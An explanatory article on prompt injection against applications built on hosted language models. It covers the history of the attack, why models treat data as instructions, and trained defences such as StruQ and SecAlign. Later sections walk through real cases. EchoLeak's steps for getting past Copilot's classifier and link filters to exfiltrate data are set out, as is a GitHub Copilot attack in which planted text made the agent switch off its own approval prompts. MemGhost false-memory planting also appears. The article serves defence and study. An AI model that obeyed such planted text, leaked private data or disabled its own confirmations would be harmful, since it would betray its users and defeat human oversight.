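# Prompt injection in applications built on third-party language models, and why their security is hard to assure

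## What is prompt injection, and who controls a hosted model?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model. The attacker puts text where the model will read it, and the text makes the model act against the wishes of whoever built or uses the software. The text can be as short as one sentence in an email, and the attacker doesn't need a password or a bug in the program's code.

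A large language model is a program that continues text. It receives the text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), predicts a likely next token, adds it to the sequence and predicts again. All the text it processes for one answer is its context. Before the model is used, training sets its weights, the many numbers that determine its predictions.

Most firms that want a language model in their product rent access to a hosted model, which a provider trains and runs on its own computers. The developer builds an application that sends text to the model through the provider's programming interface (API) and gets text back. The developer can neither see nor change the model's weights.

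### What goes to the model and what comes back

Each exchange starts with an API request, which contains everything the model will read. In 2022 developers mostly built this input by joining strings, with a fixed instruction first and the user's words after it. Today's interfaces have more structure. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, describes the input as a list of messages, each with a role that records its source. "System" messages come from OpenAI, "developer" messages from the application's maker and "user" messages from the person using it. "Assistant" messages are the model's own earlier output, and "tool" messages contain a program's output.

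The developer's standing instructions, such as "answer politely" or "never promise a refund above 50 euros", are usually called the system prompt, although OpenAI's scheme puts them in a "developer message".

The roles are ranked, with OpenAI's own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Tool messages and any quoted or untrusted text come last, under the heading "No Authority", and the model should ignore instructions in them unless someone ranked higher has delegated authority to them. This ranking describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's production models do not yet fully follow it. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says more bluntly in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that current models enforce no security boundary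 between instructions and data, because they only ever predict the next token.

A language model produces text, so an application needs tools to do things like send email. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, explains how the model and the application divide the work. The developer gives the model each tool's name, purpose and arguments. Instead of an ordinary answer, the model can then return a tool call, which is a structured request for the application to run one of these tools with particular arguments. The developer's code, not the model, runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation and sends the full conversation back in a new request. The model processes the result and either calls another tool or finishes.

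An agent is a model that works in this loop, deciding what to do next after each result. The harness is the software around the model that assembles the input, executes the tool calls and applies any checks.

Some tools, including web search and web page retrieval, run on Anthropic's own servers. This matters for security because the model can search, read the results and search again before the developer's code receives anything. The response lists what ran and what it returned, but the developer's code receives this only after the model has read the results.

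### One email through a support-mail assistant

In a hypothetical example, a developer builds an assistant that handles support mail for an online bicycle-parts shop. The assistant uses a hosted model to read inbound mail, look up customer records and send replies. Its users are the shop's support staff, who watch over the mailbox. Anyone who knows the address can write in, but the people who do are not users in this sense.

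On an ordinary morning a customer asks where her order is, and the following happens.

1. The harness assembles a first request: the system prompt, the descriptions of two tools (one looks up a customer record, the other sends a reply) and the text of her email.
2. The model returns a tool call asking for the record that belongs to her address. The harness queries the shop's database, using the shop's own credentials, and sends a second request with everything from the first plus the tool call and the record.
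3. The model now has the delivery status in its context. It returns another tool call, this time to send a reply with a given text to a given address. The harness sends the mail from the shop's account and reports success in a third request.
4. The model signals that it has finished, and the loop ends.

Suppose an attacker writes the email. Most of it is a plausible question about a late parcel, but one sentence instructs the model to include another customer's details in the reply. That sentence enters the context at step 1, a few lines below the system prompt, and stays there in the second and third requests because the harness sends the whole conversation each time. If the model follows the instruction, the resulting tool call looks like any other. The harness runs the query with the shop's credentials, which the attacker never had, and emails the answer out. This transfer of private data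 to a place the attacker can read is called exfiltration.

On paper, the email's authority depends on how the harness labels it. The *Model Spec* treats plain, unquoted instructions in a user message as candidates for the model to obey, with a user's authority. It also describes the user role as a catch-all for data. A developer who pastes the email into a user message therefore gives the stranger a user's authority under the ranking. If the same email arrived as the output of a mail-reading tool, or in a block marked as untrusted text, its instructions would carry no authority. Anthropic's interface returns tool results inside a user message, in blocks with their own label, so a developer who moves an application from one provider to another has to check again how outside text is labeled.

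Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Applications*, wrote the general pattern as a formula. The application receives a query P_U, extracts the relevant part f(P_U), fetches matching information g(f(P_U)) from a database or other source, and combines the two into the prompt that goes to the model:

P_A = α(P_U, g(f(P_U)))

Here α is whatever procedure does the combining. An outsider who can alter what g fetches can alter P_A without touching the application. The team tried this on a shopping chatbot by poisoning its product database to make it produce toxic replies. By human count, one form of poisoning succeeded in 78 percent of queries with GPT-3.5 and 88 percent with GPT-4, and another succeeded in 84 and 100 percent. Those models are long out of date and the numbers should not be applied to current ones, but the route still exists.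 In the bicycle shop, the stranger can use the email itself, which serves as P_U, or the customer record, if it contains a delivery note that customers fill in themselves.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types the hostile text into the application. OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives the example of a user who orders a car dealer's sales bot to ignore its instructions and sell a car for one dollar. The attack threatens the developer or the business that the application serves.

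In an indirect prompt injection, the hostile text is in content that the application reads, so the attacker does not need access to the application. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model treats this data as an instruction. The stranger's email to the bicycle shop is another example. The user has done nothing wrong and may never find out about the attack.

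Some cases fall between direct and indirect injection. A user may paste a web article into a chat for a summary, unaware that it ends with an instruction for the assistant to search the user's mail and forward what it finds. The instruction arrives in the user's own message, but the user is the victim, so it makes more sense to count this as indirect.

A jailbreak is an attempt by the user to make a model break its provider's rules. A member of the shop's staff who coaxes the model into explaining how to build a weapon has jailbroken it, but nobody has slipped instructions past the developer. In *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, Willison (2024) complained that people keep using "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking. By his test, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes, prompt injection requires an application that joins trusted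 text from the developer with untrusted text from someone else. An attack can combine prompt injection and jailbreaking when the planted text uses jailbreaking techniques.

The term "prompt injection" is not used consistently. According to the security vendor Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, two standard references, the 2025 OWASP list of risks in language-model applications and the MITRE ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, both classify jailbreaking as prompt injection. Pillar Security has products to sell, but it seems right to warn that "prompt injection protection" on a product page may cover any of these attacks or only one. Providers have begun to report the attacks separately. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that when OpenAI added prompt-injection results to the published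 safety documentation of its GPT-5.6 models in August 2026, it gave separate figures for attacks typed into the chat and attacks hidden in content that agents process. Hidden attacks can arrive in emails, web pages, uploaded files, code repositories or tool responses.

### Where the term came from

The name dates from September 2022. On the 11th, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's main commercial model, received an order to translate a text, and the text contained an order to do something else. GPT-3 obeyed the text. It did so even when the developer's part of the prompt warned at length that such tricks might follow. A day later the programmer Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, pointed out that people were already using GPT-3's paid API to build their own software in just this way, and proposed to call the attack prompt injection. (The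 phrase had appeared in a tweet that May, but it was Willison's post that spread it.)

Willison took the name from SQL injection, an old attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query a database, and a careless program builds its query by joining a fixed command with whatever a visitor typed into a form. If the visitor typed a fragment of SQL, the database runs it. Parameterised queries reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's input separately, so that the input can never run as a command. Willison hoped for a model interface that would separate instructions from input in the same way. By April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current design of language models.

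Preamble had found the problem earlier but had not made it public. In *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company says it reported the problem privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, got an acknowledgement within half an hour and sent more examples the next day. Preamble published this account on 22 September, ten days after Willison's post. The following night its researcher Jon Cefalu claimed the first discovery in a reader comment on Schneier on Security's *Prompt injection extraction attacks against AI systems* (2022). In *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, written for the security firm NCC Group that December, Selvi (2022) also puts Cefalu's report before Goodside's examples, but he appears to have no evidence beyond Preamble's own.

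In all of these cases, the attacker was talking to the model directly. The indirect form came in February 2023, when Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, considered prompts written by someone other than the user. They argued that any application that fetches outside text lets strangers prompt its model remotely, and that processing such text is comparable to running a stranger's code. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications built on GPT-4. When Bing Chat was open in the browser's sidebar, instructions on a web page affected the model even if the person reading the page could not see them.

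The paper also describes several ways to deliver an injection. An attacker can leave text on a public page and wait for a search to retrieve it, email it to the victim, trick the victim into pasting it, or plant a short instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one. The harms it lists include data theft, fraud, falsified summaries and denial of service. Two of its predictions fit the bicycle shop example. An assistant that can read mail, access personal data and send mail could leak that data with no human involved. A hostile email could also make it send the same text to another assistant, spreading like a computer worm.

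### Who controls what

Four parties have a hand in the support-mail assistant, and their powers hardly overlap.

| | Provider | Developer | User (support staff) | Attacker (writes to the shop) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Holds and changes them | No access | No access | No access |
| Training | Chooses data and methods | No control | No control | No control |
| Provider-side filters | Sets and changes them | Sees their effects, such as a refusal | Sees their effects | Can only try to get past them |
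| Version | Releases and retires snapshots (dated versions) | Picks one from those on offer | No control | No control |
| System prompt | Can add messages of its own | Writes it | Perhaps a few settings | Can only try to override or extract it |
| Retrieved content | Fetches some of it, if the developer enables that | Chooses the sources | Adds questions and files | Writes the email |
| Tools | Runs some on its own servers | Defines the list and runs the rest | Perhaps switches some on or off | Can only try to steer them through the model |
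| Permissions | No say over the shop's systems | Decides what each tool may reach | Grants access and approves actions, where the design asks for it | Has none, and tries to use the application's |

The attacker writes in only one of these rows and tries to make that text control what the other rows are supposed to control. Whether this succeeds depends partly on the first three rows, which belong to the provider, so a developer who finds that the model follows instructions in hostile emails cannot repair the model. The developer can act on the lower rows, for example by allowing a reply tool to write only to the address on the customer's record. This permission limit holds whatever the model reads.

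The provider and the developer also can't fully see what the other contributes. OpenAI may insert system messages into a request, and the developer may not know that they exist or what they contain. The provider receives the finished prompt with no record of who wrote each sentence, apart from any labels the developer attached. Jiang and colleagues concluded that the provider therefore has no feasible way to check whether someone has tampered with a prompt on its way to the model. A request for a customer's record can look much the same to the provider whether the shop or a stranger wants it.

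## Why does a language model treat data as instructions?

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, and the older attack is a useful place to start because databases have a complete cure for it. Suppose the bicycle shop's website has a form where customers type their email address to see their orders. A careless programmer builds the database query by joining strings:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '" + typed + "'"
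```

SELECT, FROM and WHERE belong to the command, and the single quotation marks show where the value starts and stops. A customer who types an ordinary address sees her own orders. If an attacker types a quotation mark, it closes the value early, and the database reads the rest of his text as part of the command. If he adds a condition that is always true, he gets everybody's orders. The database parsed the string correctly by the rules of SQL, but the string contained no record of which characters the programmer wrote.

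The parameterised version sends two things instead of one:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = ?"
value = typed
```

The database parses the query with the question mark still in it, which fixes the structure of the command before the typed text is added. The database then compares the text, as a value, with the addresses on file, even if the text contains quotation marks or entire SQL commands. The programmer doesn't need to know which attacks exist, because the database never parses the text as a command.

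*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) traces the same fault to early payphones. The telephone switch treated a 2600-hertz tone on the voice line as a signal that the caller had hung up. A toy whistle from a cereal box happened to produce that tone, and people who blew it into the handset could make free calls. Telephone companies ended this by separating the control signals from the voice channel, so no sound a caller made could act as a command.

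### One sequence of tokens

The role labels on API messages look like a separation of this kind. But before the model processes a request, the provider's software joins all the messages into one sequence of tokens, with special marker tokens where one message ends and the next begins. The model then computes

p(next token | all tokens so far)

and the developer's tokens and the stranger's tokens both stand to the right of the bar.

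A language model first uses a lookup table to turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) explain in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that instructions and data share the same table, so the word "send" gets the same vector in the system prompt and in a hostile email. They compared published system prompts with 50,000 user messages and found that between 62 and 82 percent of the distinct tokens in the prompts also appeared in the messages, depending on how the model splits words.

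The network then updates the vector at each position by attention, a weighted sum over the positions the model has read:

new vector = Σ (trusted positions) α_j v_j + Σ (untrusted positions) α_j v_j

Here v_j is the contribution from position j, and α_j is the weight the model gives it. If every weight in the second sum were zero, the model could not read the customer's email. But it has to read the email to answer the customer, so the email also affects which tool call it makes.

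The model still has information about where text came from. Its input includes each token's position and the markers, and its training included many conversations in which the text after a system marker shaped the answer. But the markers are cues, and their effect depends on what the model has learned about them.

A SQL parser rejects a misspelled command, but a language model can follow text that only resembles the start of a new task. Chen and colleagues showed this in a test on Llama-7B, a small model from 2023 with no defence. When they simply added an order to the end of the data, the model followed it in 6 percent of cases. When they first added a fake answer to the original task and then imitated the markers that open a new one, it followed the order in 96 percent. They also tried markers with a typing error or a different number of symbols, and the best of these again reached 96 percent.

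A model's tendency to follow instructions also comes from training. The first stage of training only teaches it to continue text. A second stage, called instruction tuning, teaches it to answer requests, using many examples of instructions paired with good responses. Chen and colleagues regard this stage as a main cause of prompt injection because it teaches the model to follow instructions wherever they appear in the input.

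### The confusable deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. The bicycle shop's assistant becomes one when the stranger's email gets it to look up another customer's record. In ordinary software, a programmer can usually fix this, for instance by making the program check whose request it is serving before it uses its privileges.

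David C, writing for the National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy". Fixes for SQL injection and similar faults enforce a distinction between data and instructions that the underlying machine can act on, but a language model has no such distinction. Filters, training and markers are attempts to add one from outside, so he expects them to make attacks rarer without ending them. He concludes that an application that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

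He also calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous, because people who know web security may expect to find an equivalent of the parameterised query. Chen and colleagues had used the same comparison to design a defence, proposing to change the interface so that instructions and data arrive separately and to train a model to treat them differently.

The main question is whether training can teach a language model the distinction between instructions and data that is built into a SQL parser. David C's account of the mechanism is right, but it doesn't answer this question, because a model without a built-in distinction might still learn a very dependable one. He mostly allows for that possibility, writing that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated", although in one place he says outright that the risk can't be.

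### Marking the data

To distinguish the defences, let x be the whole input, y a complete response and θ the model's weights, so that the model assigns each response a probability p_θ(y | x). The developer of an application on a hosted model can change only x, while the provider can also change θ.

The easiest way to change the model's input is to put delimiters, such as a pair of tags, around the untrusted text and tell the model in the system prompt that anything between them is data. An attacker who guesses the closing tag can include it in the untrusted text, so that whatever he writes next appears to be outside the delimiters.

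Spotlighting, a group of techniques from Microsoft, makes the marking harder to escape by spreading it through the text. One variant puts an unusual character between all the words, and another encodes the whole email in a different alphabet that the model can decode. Every part of the email then looks different from the developer's instructions. David C reports that such marking can make injection harder, and that even simple tags can help.

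Marking replaces x with x′ in the hope that p_θ(obey the email | x′) is lower than p_θ(obey the email | x). It often is, because the model has learned from earlier examples to treat marked and quoted text as something to discuss. But marking does not change θ, and no rule in the model sets the probability of obeying marked text to zero.

### Training the model to respect the marks

Instruction-hierarchy training, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, changes the model's parameters θ using examples in which instructions conflict and the correct response follows the higher-ranked one. This is how a model learns a ranking like the one in the *Model Spec*. The training makes the model more likely to follow the higher-ranked message in situations like those in the examples.

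StruQ has only two ranks, instructions and data, but it describes its method in full. First, a program outside the model, called the front-end, assembles the input. It separates the instructions from the data with reserved tokens that are not used for ordinary words, and deletes any text in the data that would produce one of these markers. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because removing one marker could join the text on either side into another. This prevents an attacker from inserting the real markers through the data.

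This much resembles a parameterised query, since the input now records reliably where the data begins. A database would go on to enforce that record, whereas a language model has to learn to respect it. Chen and colleagues took an ordinary instruction-tuning dataset and left half the examples as they were. Where one of the remaining examples came with data, they planted a second instruction in that data, about half the time behind imitation markers, and kept the answer to the first instruction as the correct response. Examples without data stayed unchanged. Training then minimises

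L = −log p_θ(y_good | x)

where x is the input with its planted instruction and y_good is the response that ignores it. The loss L falls as the probability of y_good rises.

With the result, no handwritten attack succeeded more than 2 percent of the time. Attacks that a computer optimised against the model itself succeeded more often. The strongest uses the model's weights to search for a string of tokens that produces the attacker's output. It still succeeded on 58 percent of test inputs with Llama-7B, down from 97 percent.

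Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, blame the loss function for this weakness. A model with a vocabulary of V tokens can produce V^L different responses of length L, and raising the probability of one good response constrains the others very little. The response the attacker wants may hardly move. Their remedy is to show the model both responses. Each training example has an input x with a planted instruction, the response y_good that ignores it and the response y_bad that obeys it. Training minimises

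L = −log σ( β log [p_θ(y_good | x) / p_ref(y_good | x)] − β log [p_θ(y_bad | x) / p_ref(y_bad | x)] )

Here p_ref is the model before this training, σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant set to 0.1. Each fraction divides a response's current probability by its probability under p_ref. The loss falls when the first fraction grows or the second shrinks, so training widens the gap between the two responses. The comparison with p_ref keeps the model from changing too much.

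On Llama-7B, the team found that StruQ lowered the average log-probability of the bad response to about −140, and SecAlign lowered it to about −300. On two newer models of seven and eight billion weights, the strongest optimised attacks succeeded on 89 and 97 percent of 208 test inputs without a defence. StruQ reduced those rates to 27 and 45 percent, and SecAlign reduced them to 1 and 8 percent.

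Since a log-probability of −140 already means that a response will practically never appear, it may seem odd that StruQ failed so often. But that figure is an average for particular responses to inputs that the researchers chose, and an attacker chooses his own x. Ideal training would search for the worst input at every step and minimise the loss on that one:

minimise over θ: average over examples of [ maximum over attacks x of L(θ, x) ]

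Chen and colleagues explain that existing search methods are too slow to generate attacks for training, so they trained on simple ready-made attacks instead. Even with a faster search, training would cover only the attacks the search found. SecAlign did impressively well against attacks it had never seen, which led the team to suggest that models secure against prompt injection "may be possible". Less than a year later, *May I have your Attention?* (2025) described attacks that broke such defences. These attacks were designed around the internal architecture of the defended models.

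There is also some evidence that this training can teach the wrong lesson. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) tested an email assistant running on a 70-billion-weight Llama model and on a version of that model with SecAlign training. The user asked only for a summary of the mail, but the emails invited the assistant to send a reply. The ordinary model sent one in 50 to 54 percent of cases, depending on the wording of the email, and the SecAlign version in 85 to 88 percent. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian think the training may have taught the model to resist text that looks like an injection without teaching it what the user had authorised. In another test, on emails with more obvious injections, neither model sent anything. When told to flag suspicious content, the SecAlign version flagged 55 percent of the injections and the ordinary model 90 percent.

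### Building the separation into the model

All these methods keep the usual architecture, in which the same word has the same vector wherever it appears. *ASIDE* (2025) instead rotates the vector of each data token by a quarter turn, taking its numbers in pairs and replacing each (a, b) with (−b, a). "Send" in an instruction and "send" in an email therefore enter the network as different vectors. An attacker cannot undo the rotation by anything he writes, because the software that assembles the input determines which tokens to rotate.

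Pant and colleagues count ASIDE as the kind of separation that models need, which seems too generous given their own reasoning. They point out that even perfect knowledge of where a token came from does not stop it from influencing the output. ASIDE's rotated vectors still pass through the same attention layers as everything else, so although nobody can forge the mark, the model must still learn how to respond to it.

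A stricter design would forbid some of the influence outright, for example by blocking attention from untrusted text to the parts of the network that choose tool calls. But useful tool calls often depend on untrusted text. The bicycle shop's assistant can't look up an order without using the number in the email. In June 2026, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* still listed typed regions of context and attention that tracks the source of text as directions for research, and warned that labels must not be "merely decorative". Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security said at a conference the same month that models still had no reliable way to enforce such boundaries (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). A developer who rents a hosted model has to wait for the provider to adopt one of these designs.

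### Has anyone proved that the problem can't be fixed?

Nobody can prove that a model with the trained defences above is safe, but this does not show that no model can be safe. Proving that would take a mathematical argument that covers every model of the relevant kind, including ones that nobody has trained yet. Three papers from 2026 offer impossibility results, but none of them contains such a proof.

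Pant and colleagues come closest in what they claim. They require a model's decisions to refuse, call a tool or write to memory to depend only on what untrusted text means, and never on how the attacker has encoded it. If u and u′ mean the same thing and s is the developer's text, then

P(decision | s, u) = P(decision | s, u′)

They argue first that a model can't perfectly recover where a piece of text came from. If it has to guess the source from an internal vector, and both sources are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is

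½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce identical distributions of vectors and 1 if the two never overlap. For the vectors in the lookup table the overlap is plain, since both sources use the word "the". For vectors deeper in the network, after the markers and positions have had their effect, the paper assumes the overlap. Measurements on one small model are consistent with the assumption but don't establish it.

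The main step of the proof is that an attacker can express one meaning in endlessly many ways, but training covers only finitely many, and good behaviour on those does not guarantee good behaviour on the rest. That is correct, and it is the ordinary limit of learning from examples. The paper then concludes that the equation must fail for some wording outside the training set, which doesn't follow, because the lack of a guarantee doesn't mean that the equation fails. A model that refused every request would be useless, but it would satisfy the equation for all wordings, even though no finite set of examples could have certified that it did.

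The equation is also an odd test of prompt injection. A model would pass if it followed every injected instruction, however the attacker phrased it, but would fail if the phrasing slightly changed its chance of making the right tool call.

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, have a sounder proof of a narrower claim. They consider a wrapper D, a program that rewrites each prompt before the model sees it. Let f(x) measure how unsafe the model's behaviour on prompt x is, with everything below a threshold τ counting as safe. They ask three things of D:

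- It is continuous, so that similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- It leaves safe prompts unchanged.
- It makes every prompt safe, so that f(D(x)) < τ for all x.

If the space of prompts is connected and contains both safe and unsafe prompts, no wrapper D can be continuous, leave every safe prompt unchanged, and make every unsafe prompt safe. Some sequence of safe prompts approaches a prompt z that lies exactly at the threshold, so f(z) = τ. D leaves each prompt in the sequence unchanged, so by continuity it also leaves z unchanged. But z is unsafe, because f(z) is not below the threshold, so D has failed to make it safe.

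A computer has checked the proof, and there is no reason to doubt it, but its scope is limited. It assumes continuity, which is an idealisation because real prompts are strings of separate tokens. A prompt exactly at the threshold may also do little harm, and showing that clearly unsafe prompts survive requires a further condition on how steeply f rises. The result also leaves out most of the defences anyone would try. The paper acknowledges that the proof does not cover trained defences, new architectures, filters that reject a prompt instead of rewriting it, or human review.

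Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian question whether separating instructions from data would be enough. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The statement is data, and the assistant needs it to decide correctly. A defence that stops external text from influencing any action will also block refunds that the head of department really did approve.

Their proof compares a situation in which the approval is real with one in which an attacker has invented it. The assistant observes exactly the same things in both, so it pays the refund with the same probability q. It therefore falls for the attack with probability q and wrongly blocks the honest request with probability 1 − q, and lowering one raises the other. They note that they haven't shown that such a pair of situations always exists. If the assistant can check the approval in the firm's records,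 or ask the user, it can tell these two situations apart.

That argument applies equally to a human clerk who has the same email and no way to check it, since it doesn't depend on tokens or attention. This supports the best reply to the pessimists. People often fall for fraudulent messages, but firms still let them answer the mail without proof that they can't be deceived. If training made a model as hard to fool as a careful employee, many applications could tolerate the remaining failures, much as they tolerate human ones. The missing proof of security would matter less as failures became rarer. SecAlign's resistance to attacks outside its training suggests that learned caution can generalize.

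This reply refutes the claim that prompt injection makes every application hopeless. It is a weaker reason to trust a model with a clerk's powers, because models and clerks fail differently. An attacker can test thousands of versions of an email on his own copy of an application, at little cost and without raising suspicion, then send the one that works to every business that uses the same hosted model, whereas a trick that fools one clerk may not fool the next. A clerk with doubts can also telephone the customer, but the assistant can check only if the developer has given it a way to do so.

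## What has happened when applications read hostile content?

The bicycle shop's assistant is hypothetical, but security researchers have attacked widely used products with planted text in much the same way. They normally report the flaw to the vendor and publish after it is fixed, so the best-documented cases are demonstrations. Searches of the public web and phishing mail have also found text planted by other people, but provide much less evidence about whether it works.

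### An email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. When an employee asks it a question, it searches the employee's mailbox, files and chats for relevant passages and adds them to the context of a language model, which writes the answer. According to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), the model was OpenAI's GPT-4, so Copilot was built on another company's model.

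Ravia's team at the security firm Aim Security found a way to steal data through Copilot in January 2025 and named it EchoLeak. Only a firm's employees can use its Copilot, but anyone can send one of them an email, and the attacker needed no other access. The email had to overcome several obstacles:

1. The model had to read it. Copilot retrieves only passages that resemble the employee's question, so the team wrote a long email with sections on subjects that employees often ask about, such as onboarding and leave, and put its instructions in every section.
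2. Microsoft ran a classifier, a program trained to recognise injected instructions, on the text before the model saw it. The team worded its instructions as if they were for the person who received the email and never mentioned an AI. The classifier let them through.
3. The data needed a way out, and Copilot could not send email. But it could write a web address in its answer, and an address can contain data. If the model adds a password to the end of a link, anyone who opens the link delivers the password to the owner of the website. Copilot deleted outside links from its answers, but only when they had the most common notation, so the team used another.
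4. A link works only if the employee clicks on it. The team had the model present the address as the location of an image, which a browser fetches by itself when it displays the answer.
5. The Copilot page let the browser load images only from a list of approved domains, and the attacker's was not among them. However, the list did include a Microsoft Teams service that fetched other addresses on request. The browser asked Teams for the image, and Teams passed the request, with the data in it, to the attacker's server.

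To trigger the attack, the employee only had to ask Copilot about one of the email's subjects. Reddy and Gujral (2025) write in *EchoLeak*, a case study of the attack, that the result would have looked like a broken image or link. The email also included an instruction to Copilot not to mention it as a source. Anything in the model's context could leak, including the conversation so far and whatever Copilot had retrieved from mail, files and chats.

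Ravia calls the central fault an "LLM scope violation", because text from outside the firm directed the model to data inside the firm. This made Copilot a confused deputy. He considers the clearest warning sign to be the email's instruction to its reader to use information from outside the email.

Microsoft began repairs in the spring of 2025, finished them on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June under the number CVE-2025-32711. (CVE numbers identify publicly known security flaws.) INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a Spanish government database, rates the flaw as critical, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. The official record, reproduced in the GCVE database of flaws, tags it as existing only in a hosted service, so customers had nothing to install. Ravia knew of no setting that would have protected them before the repair.

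The repairs that Reddy and Gujral report all change the software around the model. Copilot began to strip embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from outside content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations. Neither change makes the model less likely to follow an instruction in an email it reads.

Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the EchoLeak flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. EchoLeak was therefore a demonstration against a live product, although Reddy and Gujral's subtitle calls it a "real-world" exploit. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, called it an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products, in which the model puts private data into a link. Some coverage presented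 it as more novel, such as Goldman's (2025) report in Fortune that it was the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning that the victim doesn't have to click on anything.

Both descriptions are fair. According to Ravia, the earlier attacks either required the user to point the chatbot at a hostile page or could extract only very limited data, and EchoLeak had neither restriction. Willison argues that each time, the application had access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta". Microsoft's repairs mostly removed the way to send data out.

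Microsoft has since fixed, again on its own servers, at least one other flaw through which an outsider could obtain information from Microsoft 365 Copilot. Its advisory, *CVE-2026-42824*, classifies the flaw as command injection, a category that can include prompt injection but also covers older kinds of attack.

### A coding agent that switched off its own confirmations

GitHub Copilot, a different product despite its name, helps programmers write code inside an editor. In agent mode it can change files and run terminal commands, normally after the programmer approves. *GitHub Copilot*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes how planted text could remove that approval step.

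The attack started with instructions planted in something Copilot read while working, such as a source file, a web page or a bug report on GitHub. Copilot could change files in the project folder and save them to disk immediately, without approval. The folder also contained the editor's settings, including an experimental option, available in the ordinary version, that switched off all confirmations. The planted instructions made Copilot turn on this option and then run a command without asking permission.

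In the first demonstration, the command opened the computer's calculator, a customary and harmless way to prove that an attacker can run programs. In another, Copilot downloaded malware and connected the computer to a remote control server. An attacker with this access could also plant the instructions in the programmer's other projects, which would spread the attack to colleagues who downloaded them.

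A person reading the file might notice the instructions. A version written in invisible characters also worked, but unreliably. Models often refused to follow it, and the editor usually showed a warning about the characters.

The blog Embrace The Red, which demonstrated the attack in VS Code, reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, reproduced the attack, replied some weeks later that it was already tracking the problem, and released a fix in August. At least two other researchers had also found the flaw. Microsoft's entry in the public register, CVE Program's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), gives it the number CVE-2025-53773 and a severity of 7.8 out of 10. The entry lists the affected versions as those of Visual Studio 2022, a separate Microsoft editor, from 17.14.0 and before 17.14.12, so this fix changed the editor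 rather than the model, and users had to install it.

This case was also a demonstration. In the register, CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, lists exploitation as "none". But CISA made that assessment on 13 August 2025, one day after the flaw became public, so it doesn't cover any later attacks on people who were slow to update.

A more resistant model would probably not have prevented the attack. GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin tested several models for prompt injection through Copilot in VS Code, and the technology news site The Stack reported his results. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted best, but he could still trick it reliably. He concluded that user confirmations remain necessary for now. In this attack, the planted text had switched those confirmations off, which was possible because the agent could edit the rules that restrained it.

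Embrace The Red found several other configuration files that Copilot could change with similar results. It also warned that programmers often run more than one agent in the same folder, where one agent can rewrite another's permissions. In November 2025 a researcher claimed on social media to have bypassed the August fix, and pointed to a newer Microsoft fix, for CVE-2025-64660. Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773*, a page that collects mentions of the original flaw, reproduces the post, but the post gives too little detail to verify the claim.

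### Attacks on agents in 2026

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July 2026 that four research teams had broken AI agents within about ten days. In its first example, the firm Manifold Security showed that any other extension in the user's browser could forge a click that Anthropic's Claude for Chrome treated as the user's own, and so make it read the user's mail and documents. This isn't prompt injection, because the attacker needs software on the victim's computer rather than text in the model's input. Two other attacks in July used text alone.

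One attack, MemGhost, plants false memories in AI agents. The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026) explains how it works on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. OpenClaw keeps notes about its user in text files and reads the most important ones at the start of every session. The attacker sends an email to someone whose agent checks the inbox. Text in the email gets the agent to write a false statement into the notes with its usual file tool and not mention it in its reply. In later conversations, the agent treats the statement as a fact about the user. In one test, the false statement was that the user's daily limit on the payment service Zelle had risen to $10,000.

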